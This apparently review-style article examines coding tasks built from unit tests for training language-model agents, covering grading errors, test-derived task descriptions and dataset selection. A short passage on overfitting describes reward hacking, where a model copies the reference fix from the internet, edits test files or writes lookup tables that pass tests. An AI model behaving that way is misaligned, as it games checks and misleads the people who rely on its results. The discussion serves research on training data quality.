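# Coding Tasks Built from Unit Tests as Training Data: What They Leave Out and How They Mislead

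## What is a coding task built from unit tests, and how is a model trained on it?

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. Most large software projects keep hundreds or thousands of them in a test suite, which programmers run after a change to find out if they broke something. Researchers now use the same tests to train language models to program. They give a model a copy of a project and a request, let it change the code, and then run the tests to decide whether its solution counts as correct. This kind of exercise is a test-derived task.

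Unit tests make grading cheap because a computer can grade an attempt without anyone reading it, but a test checks only what its author thought to check. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that unit tests scale well and are fairly robust but cover only a small part of intent, meaning what the person who wants the change needs, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

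### The parts of a task

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, represent a task as a triple $(D, C, T)$: a description, a codebase and tests. The model receives the description, also called the task statement, and can explore the codebase. It usually works as an agent, with a surrounding program that lets it open files, run commands and edit code over many turns. It then submits a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The tests that grade the patch run only after it is submitted, and they are called hidden tests because the model does not see them.

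Each task comes with a known solution, called the reference fix (many papers call it the gold patch), and two groups of hidden tests. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes once the reference fix is applied, so it checks that the requested change was made. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and must still pass after it, so it checks that existing behavior still works. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, state the grading rule as a reward, with $R(p) = 1$ if all these tests pass with patch $p$ in place and $R(p) = 0$ otherwise. A patch that passes nine of ten fail-to-pass tests therefore gets the same reward as an empty patch.

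*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a training collection called SWE-Gym. On average, a task in it has 761 tests, of which 10 are fail-to-pass, and a statement of about 240 words. The average reference fix edits 70 lines in two or three files.

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench (2023) and SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people screened by hand, use the same format to measure how many tasks a model can solve. Evidence about bad tests does not automatically carry over between benchmarks, where they distort scores, and training data, where they can change the model.

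### A small example

Suppose that a Python project for time sheets receives this request: "Add a function `parse_duration` that turns text such as `45m` or `1h30m` into a number of minutes. If the text is not a duration, raise a `ValueError`." (A `ValueError` is Python's standard signal for an unacceptable input.) The hidden tests are these:

```python
def test_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("45m") == 45

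def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 90
```

Both fail at the start, since the function does not exist yet. The project may also have an older function that does the reverse and prints 90 as `1h30m`; its test passes already and belongs to the pass-to-pass group. Here is a correct solution, which can serve as the reference fix:

```python
import re

def parse_duration(text):
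    match = re.fullmatch(r"(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?", text)
    if not text or not match:
        raise ValueError(f"invalid duration: {text!r}")
    hours, minutes = match.groups()
    return 60 * int(hours or 0) + int(minutes or 0)
```

It looks for an optional number of hours followed by an optional number of minutes, and complains about anything else. The next solution is shorter, and it is wrong:

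```python
def parse_duration(text):
    hours, _, minutes = text.rpartition("h")
    return 60 * int(hours or 0) + int(minutes.rstrip("m"))
```

The patched code splits the text at the letter h and assumes that minutes always follow. It returns 45 for `45m` and 90 for `1h30m`, so both tests pass. But it raises an error on `2h`, a valid duration, because nothing follows the h. The patch is a false positive, meaning that it is wrong but passes the tests.

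The opposite mistake needs one more test. Say the project's developers also wrote this:

```python
def test_error_message():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="invalid duration"):
        parse_duration("soon")
```

If we change only the wording of the correct solution's error message, from "invalid duration" to "not a duration", the solution still does everything requested, but the new test rejects it. This is a false negative, meaning a correct patch that the tests reject. Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish between using a test as a regression test and using it as a reward label. A test of the message's wording is a fair regression test, one that protects the project against later accidents, but it is wrong as a reward label because it separates patches by information that the model was never given.

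### Four ways to make tasks

The simplest method takes tasks from GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects. Users report bugs and request features in issues. Developers respond with pull requests, which are patches submitted for merging, often with new tests. A resolved issue can therefore supply a whole task. Its text becomes the statement, the test files in the pull request become the hidden tests, and the rest of the pull request becomes the reference fix. Pan and colleagues did this for 358 Python repositories (a repository is a project's code with its history) and got 64,689 candidates. But old code runs only with the right versions of other software. They set up 11 repositories, which took about 200 hours of human work, and ended with 2,438 tasks. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) had an agent do the setup, working out the installation and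 test commands once per repository. Their collection holds 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from 3,617 repositories, and they released more than 120,000 others whose statements a model wrote from the pull request. SWE-Universe, the pipeline behind the training tasks in *The Verification Horizon*, splits pull requests in the same way and has an agent repair any grading script that does not work.

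Many changes to a project never had an issue attached, so in *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) start from commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. They use a commit's own tests if suitable ones exist and otherwise generate some automatically. A model then writes the task statement from the change. Statements written from the code alone tended to be generic, so the researchers also gave the model the fail-to-pass tests, because they had noticed that human bug reports often include failing tests and error traces. They collected 8,135 tasks, over 2.5 times what issues would have yielded, and trained on a subset of 4,578 from ten repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench.

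Bug injection takes code that works and breaks it. Changing the 60 in `parse_duration` to a 6 makes it return 36 for `1h30m`. The test on `1h30m` now fails and becomes a fail-to-pass test, while the test on `45m` still passes. The original line is the reference fix. SWE-smith, a 2025 collection, injects bugs into Python repositories; Li and colleagues note that its tasks share an environment, which saves storage. Large collections are easy to build this way because one repository can yield any number of bugs. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports about 140,000 candidate bugs in 77 repositories. Its pipeline first records which tests exercise which functions, then uses that map to decide where to plant bugs, which raised the yield from 35.0% of candidates to 50.7%. *SWE-Hub* (2026) extends injection to several programming languages, using either fixed rules or a model to create the faults.

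In *SWE-Flow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each task is to restore functions that were removed from a project. The method traces which functions each test calls, removes them, and has a model write the task statement from the tests. It needs only a project with passing tests, not an issue, pull request or commit. As of June 2025, 74 of 150 popular Python projects met that condition once installed. Of these, 62 supplied 16,061 training tasks, and the other 12 supplied 2,020 benchmark tasks.

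The collections differ in how much of a task a person wrote. In a mined task, a user wrote the request for their own reasons, and a developer wrote the tests for that change. In *SWE-Flow*, developers wrote the tests, but nobody made the request. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic tasks offer scale and control, but suspect that they lack the noise and ambiguity of real issue reports.

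One experiment suggests that the loss may be small, at least by the usual measure. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 successful attempts at tasks with real GitHub issues and another on 400 attempts at tasks with their generated statements. The first model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 27.8%. This is decent evidence that a model can practise on generated statements and still handle human ones. However, the sample is small, and both scores came from hidden tests, so the comparison could not show whether either model met requirements that no test covers.

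### The check that admits a task

Before a task enters a collection, its makers run the hidden tests, which must fail without the reference fix and pass with it. The exact criteria vary. Pan and colleagues require that the reference fix pass more tests than the original code. Badertdinov and colleagues run the project's full suite with and without the fix, require at least one fail-to-pass test, and repeat the procedure three times to weed out tests whose results change between runs. They also ask three language models whether the issue is clear enough to act on, and keep the task only if all three agree that it is. *SWE-Flow* removes function bodies from a complete project whose tests pass, so tests that call those functions can be expected to fail.

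This check catches broken installations and tests unrelated to the change, and it guarantees that at least one patch can earn the reward. But as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out, it cannot show that every correct fix earns the reward, or that only correct fixes do. The `parse_duration` task illustrates both gaps. All three of its tests, including the one on the error message, fail before the reference fix and pass after it, so the task would be accepted into a collection. The message test would then reject a correct solution over two words. If that test were removed, the task would still pass the check, but the remaining tests would accept a function that cannot read `2h`.

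The check compares only the code before the fix with the code after it. A model in training will produce thousands of other versions that nobody has checked.

### What training does with the verdict

The simpler use of the verdict is to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. Researchers have a capable model attempt the tasks, then run the tests and discard the attempts that fail. They train another model on the full record of each passing attempt, including what the first model wrote, which files it opened, and which commands it ran. This is usually called rejection sampling. Pan and colleagues collected 491 passing attempts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaging about 19 turns each. Fine-tuning the open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on these attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved from 7.0% to 20.6%. Jain and colleagues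 did the same with 3,321 passing attempts and reached 34.4% with a model of the same family and size.

Those 3,321 attempts came from 2,048 of the 4,578 tasks. The other tasks contributed none, and the verdicts alone don't show which were too hard and which had tests that rejected correct solutions.

*SWE-Flow* is an exception to this pattern. Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the reference fixes, so they used tests to build the exercises but not to filter the model's attempts. They mention reinforcement learning only as a future application. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three uses of tests: building a task from test runs, rewarding a model during training, and showing a model its failed tests while it works.

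Reinforcement learning uses the verdict as a reward. The model being trained attempts the task, each attempt receives 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In a common procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times (eight in the experiments of Zhang, Xu and colleagues). GRPO scores each attempt against the others in the group, then makes the model more likely to do what the better attempts did and less likely to do what the worse ones did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their scores don't differ, and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

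Wrong verdicts therefore do different damage in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A false positive harms both, because fine-tuning trains the model to copy the wrong patch and reinforcement learning rewards it. A false negative removes one good example from fine-tuning, which may not matter much if others are available. In reinforcement learning, failed attempts also affect training. Suppose that eight attempts at `parse_duration` are all correct, but five say "not a duration" and three happen to say "invalid duration". The message test passes only the three, so GRPO pushes the model towards them and away from the five, although the two groups differ only in how they guessed the expected wording.

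### Three meanings of "overfitting"

Writers on this subject use "overfitting" to mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A patch overfits its tests when it gives the right results for the inputs they use but doesn't meet the requirement behind them. The version of `parse_duration` that fails on `2h` is an example. An extreme case would be a lookup table that returns 45 for `45m`, 90 for `1h30m` and nothing for any other text. Test overfitting is a property of a piece of code, regardless of how the code was produced, and a careful human programmer could have made the `2h` mistake. Detecting it requires more inputs or a careful reader.

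A model can also learn to exploit tests in general. *The Verification Horizon* separates wrong passes caused by gaps in the tests from those in which the model actively uses a leak, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet or editing the test files. The second kind is reward hacking, meaning that the model gets the reward without doing the intended task. The patch can still be flawless, since a copied reference fix is correct code, so the evidence of hacking is in the record of how the model obtained it. The two kinds can overlap. The same paper lists overfitting to visible tests as a shortcut behaviour, and the lookup table would qualify if a model produced it because such tables had earned reward before, though a single patch rarely shows whether that was the reason.

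Lastly, a model can become fitted to a narrow kind of task, so that what it has learned does not carry over to other work, even if it neither cheats nor writes code that merely matches the tests. Pan and colleagues find that models do worse on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench, and suggest two possible reasons, overfitting to SWE-bench in this sense and the greater difficulty of SWE-Gym's repositories. The only way to find out is to test the model on something else. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report clear gains for their fine-tuned model, for example from 46% to 76% of the tasks from the date library arrow, though none on those from pandas, a data analysis library (in the output format where the untrained model did best). The 12 projects in that comparison were absent from the training data, but their tasks were made by the same process. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use a broader test in their 2026 experiments.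 They train on Python tasks from SWE-Gym and also measure the result on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with other repositories, other programming languages and a different agent program around the model.

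## How is a requirement recovered from a test, and what is lost?

SWE-Flow has a language model write the task description from the tests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues justify this by saying that unit tests "inherently encapsulate high-level requirements". Whether they are right depends on how much of a requirement the method's steps preserve.

### From the tests to a task description

The method first runs the project's test suite while a monitoring program records which functions call which. The monitor ignores calls to code outside the project, such as Python's standard library. The remaining calls in each test form its runtime dependency graph, in which an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that function $u$ called function $v$. The researchers acknowledge that tracing can miss calls in programs that run asynchronously or in several processes.

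Take the time-sheet project again. It has `parse_duration` with three tests (two on durations, one on the error message) and the older function that does the reverse, here called `format_duration`, with one test. Suppose it also has a test that uses both:

```python
def test_round_trip():
    assert parse_duration(format_duration(90)) == 90
```

The graph of `test_minutes` has one arrow, from the test to `parse_duration`, because all the other code that runs is part of Python. The graph of `test_round_trip` has two arrows.

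Next, the method arranges the functions into a development schedule, an order in which someone could have built the project from nothing. It groups the tests that run the same set of project functions, sorts the groups by the size of that set, and works upwards from the smallest. If group $i$ runs the functions $F_i$, the new work is

$$N_i = F_i \setminus (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_{i-1}).$$

If $N_i$ contains any functions, writing them becomes a new step. If it is empty, the group's tests join the previous step. In the example, the three tests of `parse_duration` form one group and the test of `format_duration` forms another, each with one function. If `parse_duration` comes first, the round-trip test joins the step for `format_duration` because it introduces no new function. The schedule therefore attaches the round-trip requirement to whichever function came later, even though it concerns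 both equally.

For each step, the method then strips the code. It deletes the body of any function that a test calls directly, and has a language model write a new docstring (the explanatory text at the top of a Python function) from the original code. Helper functions that the tests reach only indirectly disappear completely, so that a solver can organise the work differently. The difference between the full project and the stripped one is the reference fix. What remains of `parse_duration` might look like this:

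```python
def parse_duration(text):
    """Convert a duration such as "1h30m" to minutes.

    Hours and minutes are both optional. Raises ValueError
    if the text does not match.
    """
```

Finally, a language model receives the code of the step's tests, along with two worked examples, and writes the description. For `parse_duration` it might produce this:

> Implement `parse_duration(text)`, which converts a duration string to a whole number of minutes. For example, `"45m"` gives 45 and `"1h30m"` gives 90. For an invalid string such as `"soon"`, raise a `ValueError` whose message contains "invalid duration".

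This task is better than the one mined from an issue in one respect, because the solver now knows the wording of the error message and correct solutions no longer fail the test over a wrong guess. But a phrase that the developer may have typed without thinking has become a requirement. The description also doesn't mention `2h`. Only the docstring hints that hours can stand alone, and it came from the code, so even SWE-Flow doesn't get all its requirements from the tests.

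To choose a model to write the descriptions, Zhang, Yang and colleagues read a sample from four models and found the quality largely the same. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which was open and cheap. Their review suggests that the models derive much the same requirements from a test, but it can't show that those requirements match what the projects' developers wanted, since nobody asked the developers.

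### The three reasons for trusting tests

Zhang, Yang and colleagues give three reasons for deriving descriptions from tests: test-driven development, explicit context and precision.

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code, so the tests document what the code is meant to do. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* describes a cycle in which a programmer writes a test and sees it fail, writes enough code to make it pass, and then improves the design while the tests keep passing. The test can serve as a specification because the programmer knows what is wanted before writing it. In SWE-Flow, a model lacks this knowledge and tries to infer it from the test. SWE-Flow also does not establish that the developers of its projects wrote their tests first. It orders the steps by how many functions the tests run, without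 looking at the project's history, so the survey calls the result a synthesized arrangement rather than an observation of how anyone worked.

A test written after the code may record only what the code did. Suppose that `format_duration` turns 60 into `1h0m`, and that a developer ran the function and pasted its output into a test to guard against regressions. The test would be the same whether users wanted `1h0m` or would have preferred `1h`. SWE-Flow also keeps only tests that pass, which makes sense for grading but excludes any test that fails because the code does not yet do what its developers want. Such a test contains information about intent that the code lacks.

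A better argument is that tests provide explicit context. A test shows real inputs and expected outputs, which settle questions that a function's name leaves open, such as whether `parse_duration` returns a number of minutes or a time object. Jain and colleagues, for example, found that their generated issues were too generic until they gave the model the failing tests. But this context only covers how the code behaves on a few inputs and leaves out the situation in which someone needed the code.

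A test is precise about the input it uses, but a requirement is usually a rule about all inputs, and infinitely many rules agree with any three examples. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) describe a task to compute the $n$-th Fibonacci number, with tests for $n = 0$, $8$ and $12$. One solution returns 0 if `n == 0`, the other if `n <= 0`. Both pass and would earn full reward, but for a negative $n$ the first crashes and the second returns 0. The researchers suggest that returning 0 is arguably better, then add in a footnote that raising a specific error might be better still, because the standard sequence has no negative terms. The tests don't settle this choice because none of them uses a negative $n$. In another footnote, Gorinski and colleagues concede that exact evaluation would need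 a test for every edge case, and that they assume a subset is enough.

SWE-Flow also gives some of the precision away again, since it translates the tests into ordinary language before the solver reads them.

I therefore accept the premise only in a weak form. Tests in a maintained project are evidence of intent, because somebody thought these particular results worth protecting, but they are only a sample of the requirement.

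### What a reader of tests has to guess

The most useful thing missing from a test is the reason for the behaviour, because developers can use it to work out cases that nobody listed. If a user had explained that employees copy durations from a calendar program, a developer could have looked at that program, seen that it writes `2h`, and handled that format without a test. Given only `45m` and `1h30m`, most programmers would correctly guess that `2h` should work, but they would be relying on knowledge of time sheets that is not in the tests.

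The relative importance of requirements is also lost. For somebody filling in a time sheet, a crash on a common input is much worse than an awkward error message. But the grading rule gives the test on the message the same weight as the test on `1h30m`, because a patch has to pass both.

Code can also behave in ways that nobody chose. The correct version of `parse_duration` accepts `1h90m` and returns 150, because its pattern puts no limit on the minutes. The developer may have wanted to be lenient, or the case may never have come up. A description written from the tests would omit this behavior, while one written from the code might present it as an intended feature. A reader can't tell from either source whether a solution that rejects `1h90m` is wrong.

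### Descriptions written from more than tests

Other methods give the writing model more information. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), the collection of injected bugs, gives the model the change that introduced the bug, the code of one randomly chosen fail-to-pass test, and the output of the test suite with the bug in place. The model then writes text in the style of a GitHub issue, including a snippet that reproduces the problem. The median task has six fail-to-pass tests, so the model usually gets the code of only one of several tests that will grade the solution, although the output may reveal something about the others.

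R2E-Gym, by Jain and colleagues, gives the model that writes the issue the most material. The prompt contains the commit message, the code change, the changes to the tests, the failing tests and the results before and after the fix. It tells the model to write as a person would and to state the expected behaviour, but not to reveal the solution or name the tests. If several tests fail, the model should focus on the most informative one or on a few that show the general problem. This makes the issue more natural, but the hidden tests can then check things that the issue leaves out. SWE-Flow has less of this problem because it gives its writer all the tests of a step.

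The commit message matters because a person wrote it to explain the change, but it can also mislead. One example issue in the paper concerns aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, which refused route names that contained both dots and colons. According to the generated issue, the trouble occurred after the merge of a branch called 0.18 and goes against the purpose of the recent commit. The merge was apparently the fix itself. The model seems to have turned a message about the solution into a false history of the problem. A solver can probably still fix the bug, but the issue is an odd example for anyone learning how users describe their needs.

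*SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that resembles SWE-Flow more closely. It also traces the functions that tests run and blanks out their bodies, in 600 tasks from 105 repositories and six programming languages. The model that writes the task descriptions sees the original functions and the surrounding repository as well as the tests. It must explain what the missing functionality is for, and list inputs, outputs, boundary cases, defaults, error handling and side effects. This should yield fuller descriptions, but the model still has to infer the purpose unless someone wrote it down in the repository.

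*UnitCoder* (Ma, Shao and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with code that has no tests. It extracts functions from a large collection of public code, and a model writes a test for each. If a function fails its test, another model revises it until it passes or reaches a limit on rounds. A third model then adds the docstring. In each training example, the prompt is the function's imports, first line and docstring, and the answer is the function. If a generated test checks for the wrong result, revision can make correct code incorrect, and the docstring will then describe the incorrect version.

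| Method | What the writing model works from | Human account of the change |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Flow | the tests; for the docstring, the original function | none |
| SWE-smith | the injected bug, one failing test, test output | none |
| R2E-Gym | the code change, tests, results before and after | the commit message |
| SWE-Nexus | the original functions, tests, repository | none, apart from any documentation in the repository |
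| UnitCoder | the function, revised if it failed a generated test | none |

### Agreement without independence

Suppose that `parse_duration("1h30m")` should return 90, the number of minutes, but mistakenly returns 130, and a developer has copied 130 into the test. In a task mined from GitHub, the user's issue specifies a number of minutes, so anyone who compares it with the test can see that something is wrong. In SWE-Flow, the description comes from the test, so it also specifies 130. The reference fix returns 130 and passes. Comparing the description, test and reference fix doesn't reveal the mistake, because all three contain it.

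The central weakness of deriving both the description and the grading from one source is that agreement between them is not evidence that either is right. When a user writes the issue and a developer writes the tests, their errors are at least partly independent, so a mismatch reveals a bad task and a match is mildly reassuring. When a model writes the description from the tests, we would expect a match whether or not the tests are right. The description may be faithful to the tests, and the tests to the code, even if none of them reflects the intent.

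A shared source doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the model writing the description can misread it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports 15 SWE-smith attempts whose patch followed the model-written issue more closely than the reference fix did. Comparison can reveal this kind of error, but not one that the description inherits from the tests.

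Recovering a requirement can be made less circular by using a source that people wrote for another purpose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent studies a project's documentation as well as its code, chooses a substantial feature, and removes it together with its tests. Hidden integration tests, which check several parts of a program working together, then grade the new implementation. These tests are designed to permit alternative solutions. Because documentation describes what users should expect, it can contain intent that the removed tests did not cover. But it describes the software as it exists, and the check for admitting a task is essentially the usual one.

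For teaching basic skills such as finding the relevant code and calling other functions correctly, I think an invented request is largely as good as a real one, provided that the tests check it properly. The model has to learn to build what a description asks for, even if the developers of a time-sheet program originally wanted something else. The same isn't true of learning to work out what a person needs from an incomplete request. A description written from the tests tends to state exactly what the tests check, so a solver who implements it literally gets full marks without having to think about `2h`.

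### What the training results measure

Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on SWE-Flow's training tasks in less than two hours on 128 GPUs. They then tested it on a lighter version of the SWE-Flow benchmark. The 589 tasks in this version come from the start of each of the 12 projects' schedules, where functions tend to depend on fewer others, with at most 50 tasks per project.

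The researchers asked for solutions in two formats. In the replacement format, the model writes a block of old code and the block that replaces it. In the patch format, it writes a standard patch file, which must also identify the surrounding lines correctly. Averaged over the 12 projects, the share of solved tasks rose from about 32% to 44% in the replacement format and from about 13% to 33% in the patch format. The researchers noticed that models' patch files often contained the right change with the wrong surrounding lines, so some of the larger gain in the patch format may come from learning the file format. The gain in the replacement format is harder to explain this way and is good evidence that the model got better at this kind of task.

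But the benchmark comes from the same generator as the training data, so it has the same kind of descriptions, and the tests used to write each description also grade the answer. A model can improve its score by learning how these descriptions correspond to tests, which would not help a person who writes a request in their own words. The paper reports no result on requests that people wrote.

SWE-smith does have such a result. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same family and size on 5,016 successful attempts, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, whose issues come from real users. So training on generated issues can carry over to human ones. UnitCoder's circular data also helped on benchmarks that other people made. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 36.6% to 61.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 31.0% to 40.4% on BigCodeBench, which involves calls to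 many software libraries. HumanEval is the cleaner comparison, because Ma and colleagues had trained their test-writing model on functions and tests from BigCodeBench. They also mixed another instruction dataset into the training.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the issue matters. They paired each of 600 tasks, made by undoing real pull requests, with four kinds of issue text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and they then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the successful attempts.

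| Text of the issue | Successful attempts | Solved on SWE-bench Verified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 259 | 6.4% (±1.5) |
| A fail-to-pass test | 390 | 7.3% (±1.9) |
| Written by a language model | 328 | 7.7% (±1.5) |
| Original, written by a person | 319 | 7.8% (±1.8) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generated issues are comparable to real ones, which agrees with the near tie that Jain and colleagues found. I read the table more cautiously. Even a template not written for the particular bug comes within 1.4 points of the original issue, and the margins of error overlap. If the experiment can barely distinguish a template from a real request, it can't show that generated text preserves what is valuable in the request. The number of successful attempts is more informative. Claude solved the most tasks when the issue text was one of the tests, presumably because the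 test showed part of what the grader would check.

### Coverage and the oracle problem

Code coverage is a poor guide to whether a project's tests cover its requirements, which limits the natural response of using only projects with thorough tests. Coverage is the usual measure of thoroughness and is easy to compute. It is the share of a program's lines (or branches, or functions) that run during the tests.

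The wrong version of `parse_duration` from the earlier example has two lines in its body. The tests on `45m` and `1h30m` run both, so its line coverage is 100%, but it still fails on `2h` because it has no code for a duration without minutes. Line coverage can't reveal this omission because it only measures which existing lines run.

A test can also run a line without checking what it does. If a function `add_entry` calls `parse_duration` and stores the result, its test might check only that the time sheet now has one more entry. `parse_duration` runs, so it appears in the test's dependency graph, but the test would pass whatever number it returned. The kind of tracing SWE-Flow and SWE-Nexus use has this limitation. Yu and colleagues check that blanking out the traced functions makes at least one test fail, which shows that the group as a whole matters to the tests, but not that the tests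 constrain each function. Their median task removes 35 functions, while the middle half of the tasks have between 7 and 32 scoring points, most of which are single test cases.

In an older study of ordinary software testing, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each suite detected. Larger suites covered more code and detected more faults, but among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detected faults was only low to moderate. The artificial faults were small changes to existing code, so the experiment did not include requirements that the programmers had overlooked.

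Requirement coverage would be the share of requirements whose violation at least one test detects:

$$\text{requirement coverage} = \frac{\text{requirements that the tests check}}{\text{all requirements}}$$

The share of requirements that the tests cover is hard to measure because a complete list of requirements rarely exists, whereas a computer can count the lines in a program. If a method derives the requirements from the tests, as SWE-Flow does, every requirement on the list has a test, so the result is always 100% and can't reveal requirements that the tests miss.

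More inputs alone don't solve this either. A program can easily produce thousands of strings for `parse_duration`, including `2h`, `1h90m` and the empty string, but somebody or something must decide the right answer for each. Testers call whatever makes this decision an oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. The right answer for `2h` is obvious to a person, who would still have to ask the user about `1h90m`.

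The easiest way to get the expected output for a new test is to run the existing code on the input and treat the result as correct. This works well when someone has injected a bug into sound code, because the original code is the standard for correct behavior. For a feature, it turns every accidental behavior of the first implementation into a requirement. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* therefore recommends recording who proposed each generated test's input, who determined its expected output, and what validated that output. The survey also notes that some studies of interactive programming, in which a user accepts or rejects examples, simulate the user with a reference implementation. The simulated user always has an answer, but a real user may find the question ambiguous or may never have thought about it.

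## Which kinds of software work do these tasks represent?

To turn a project's tests into tasks, researchers have to choose the project, install it and get its tests to run. Each step excludes some software. The check used to accept tasks then excludes some kinds of work from the remaining projects.

### From public code to a training set

SWE-Flow's 150 Python projects were among the most popular on libraries.io, a site that indexes published software packages. Zhang, Yang and colleagues required an open-source licence, an update within the past six months and at least 2,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). A script installed each project in a container (an isolated software environment), using the lists of required packages in the project's own files. Only 74 projects then passed all their tests. The other 76 may have had broken tests or needed something the script did not install, such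 as a database server.

Within those 74 projects, a function could become part of a task only if a passing test ran it. Suppose the time-sheet project also sends hours to a payroll company, and no test covers this because a test would need the company's server. SWE-Flow would build tasks from `parse_duration` but none from the payroll code. It also builds many tasks from each project it keeps, averaging about 259 across the 62 training projects.

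Newer collections start with far more software. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million GitHub pull requests to build SWE-rebench V2, and their counts show where pull requests were dropped.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Adds or changes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
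| Repository has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Installs, runs and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

That is one task for every 920 pull requests. Seven in ten pull requests drop out because they don't add or change a test, and fewer than one in ten of the rest link to an issue. The minimums for stars and closed issues mostly save effort. For Python, Java and Go, they were 25 stars and 15 closed issues, which kept about 20% of the repositories but roughly 80% of the tasks. Rarer languages had lower minimums to keep them in the dataset.

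Only 7% of the remaining pull requests pass the installation stage. A side experiment suggests that many of the others fail because the installation agent gets only one attempt per repository, not because the software is unusual or untestable. Badertdinov and colleagues gave the agent 103 tasks that people had already installed by hand, so all of them could run. With its best settings, the agent reproduced the manual result in 27% of cases with one attempt and in 63% with ten. Some failures do have more to do with the kind of software, such as projects that need credentials for a company's private package store.

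Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, spent more effort on each candidate. They collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and cut them to about one million, mostly by requiring tests and a linked issue. An agent then tried to set up each pull request separately, revising failed attempts, and could write its own test if the developers' tests were awkward to run. It succeeded with 75.9% of the candidates. The collection has 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories, including 90,571 tasks from pull requests without an issue. The two success rates aren't strictly comparable, because a newly written test is easier to get running than the project's own suite, but the difference is too large to attribute to the software alone.

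Most tasks in both collections are in languages other than Python. In SWE-Universe, Python accounts for 25% of tasks, JavaScript and TypeScript for 22%, Go for 15%, Java for 11% and Rust for 9%. C and C++ together make up under 5%, and C# makes up 3%. In SWE-rebench V2, Python accounts for 21.6% and Go for 20.6%. These shares depend on what people publish on GitHub and on how easy it is to install. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Chen and colleagues' agent set up 85% of the Python projects and 58% of those in C and C++. Most benchmarks still target Python, according to a survey by Li and colleagues.

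All three collections come from public repositories, so they leave out software that companies keep private. Popular public projects are often libraries that other programmers use. A bank's internal reporting system has different users, older dependencies and perhaps no tests.

### What the entry rule does to the mix

A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, which excludes refactoring on its own, one of the most common jobs in programming. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. For example, `parse_duration` and `format_duration` might each define how many minutes are in an hour. If a developer moves that number to one shared place, all tests pass both before and after the change, so it can't become a task. Refactoring can enter a collection only together with some visible change, such as a new function name that the new tests call.

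Speed improvements are similarly hard to test, because a faster function should return the same results as the slow one. A test could measure the time, but timings vary from run to run, and Badertdinov and colleagues discard tasks whose results change across three runs. They sort the pull requests in their collection into up to 12 categories, including performance, security and user interface. But these labels describe the purpose of a change, and the tests may check only an ordinary result that changed along with it. For example, a pull request that speeds up the loading of time sheets might add an option called `cache`, and its tests might check only that the option exists. The researchers plan to add speed and memory use to the reward.

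The collections also favour small changes to programs that run on their own. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, and the 90th percentile is 181 lines and nine files. Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that changed very many files or lines. Badertdinov and colleagues require a project to fit in a single container. This limits their coverage of systems with several services, an external database or a message queue, where much migration and configuration work takes place.

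Filters on issue text then remove vague requests. In SWE-rebench V2, this step removed 8,300 of the 41,349 tasks that ran and had a usable test, or a fifth. Removing them is reasonable because the model has nobody to ask what an unclear issue means. But developers make unclear requests too, and a model trained on the remaining tasks gets less practice in finding out what they want.

Researchers can relax these conditions. SWE-rebench V2, for example, has extra tasks based on pull requests without an issue, which cover work that nobody reported as a problem. A model wrote the statements for these tasks, and they can reveal too much about the solution. In a check of 509 such statements, another model classified 23.0% as revealing some detail of the implementation and 2.4% as revealing the solution itself.

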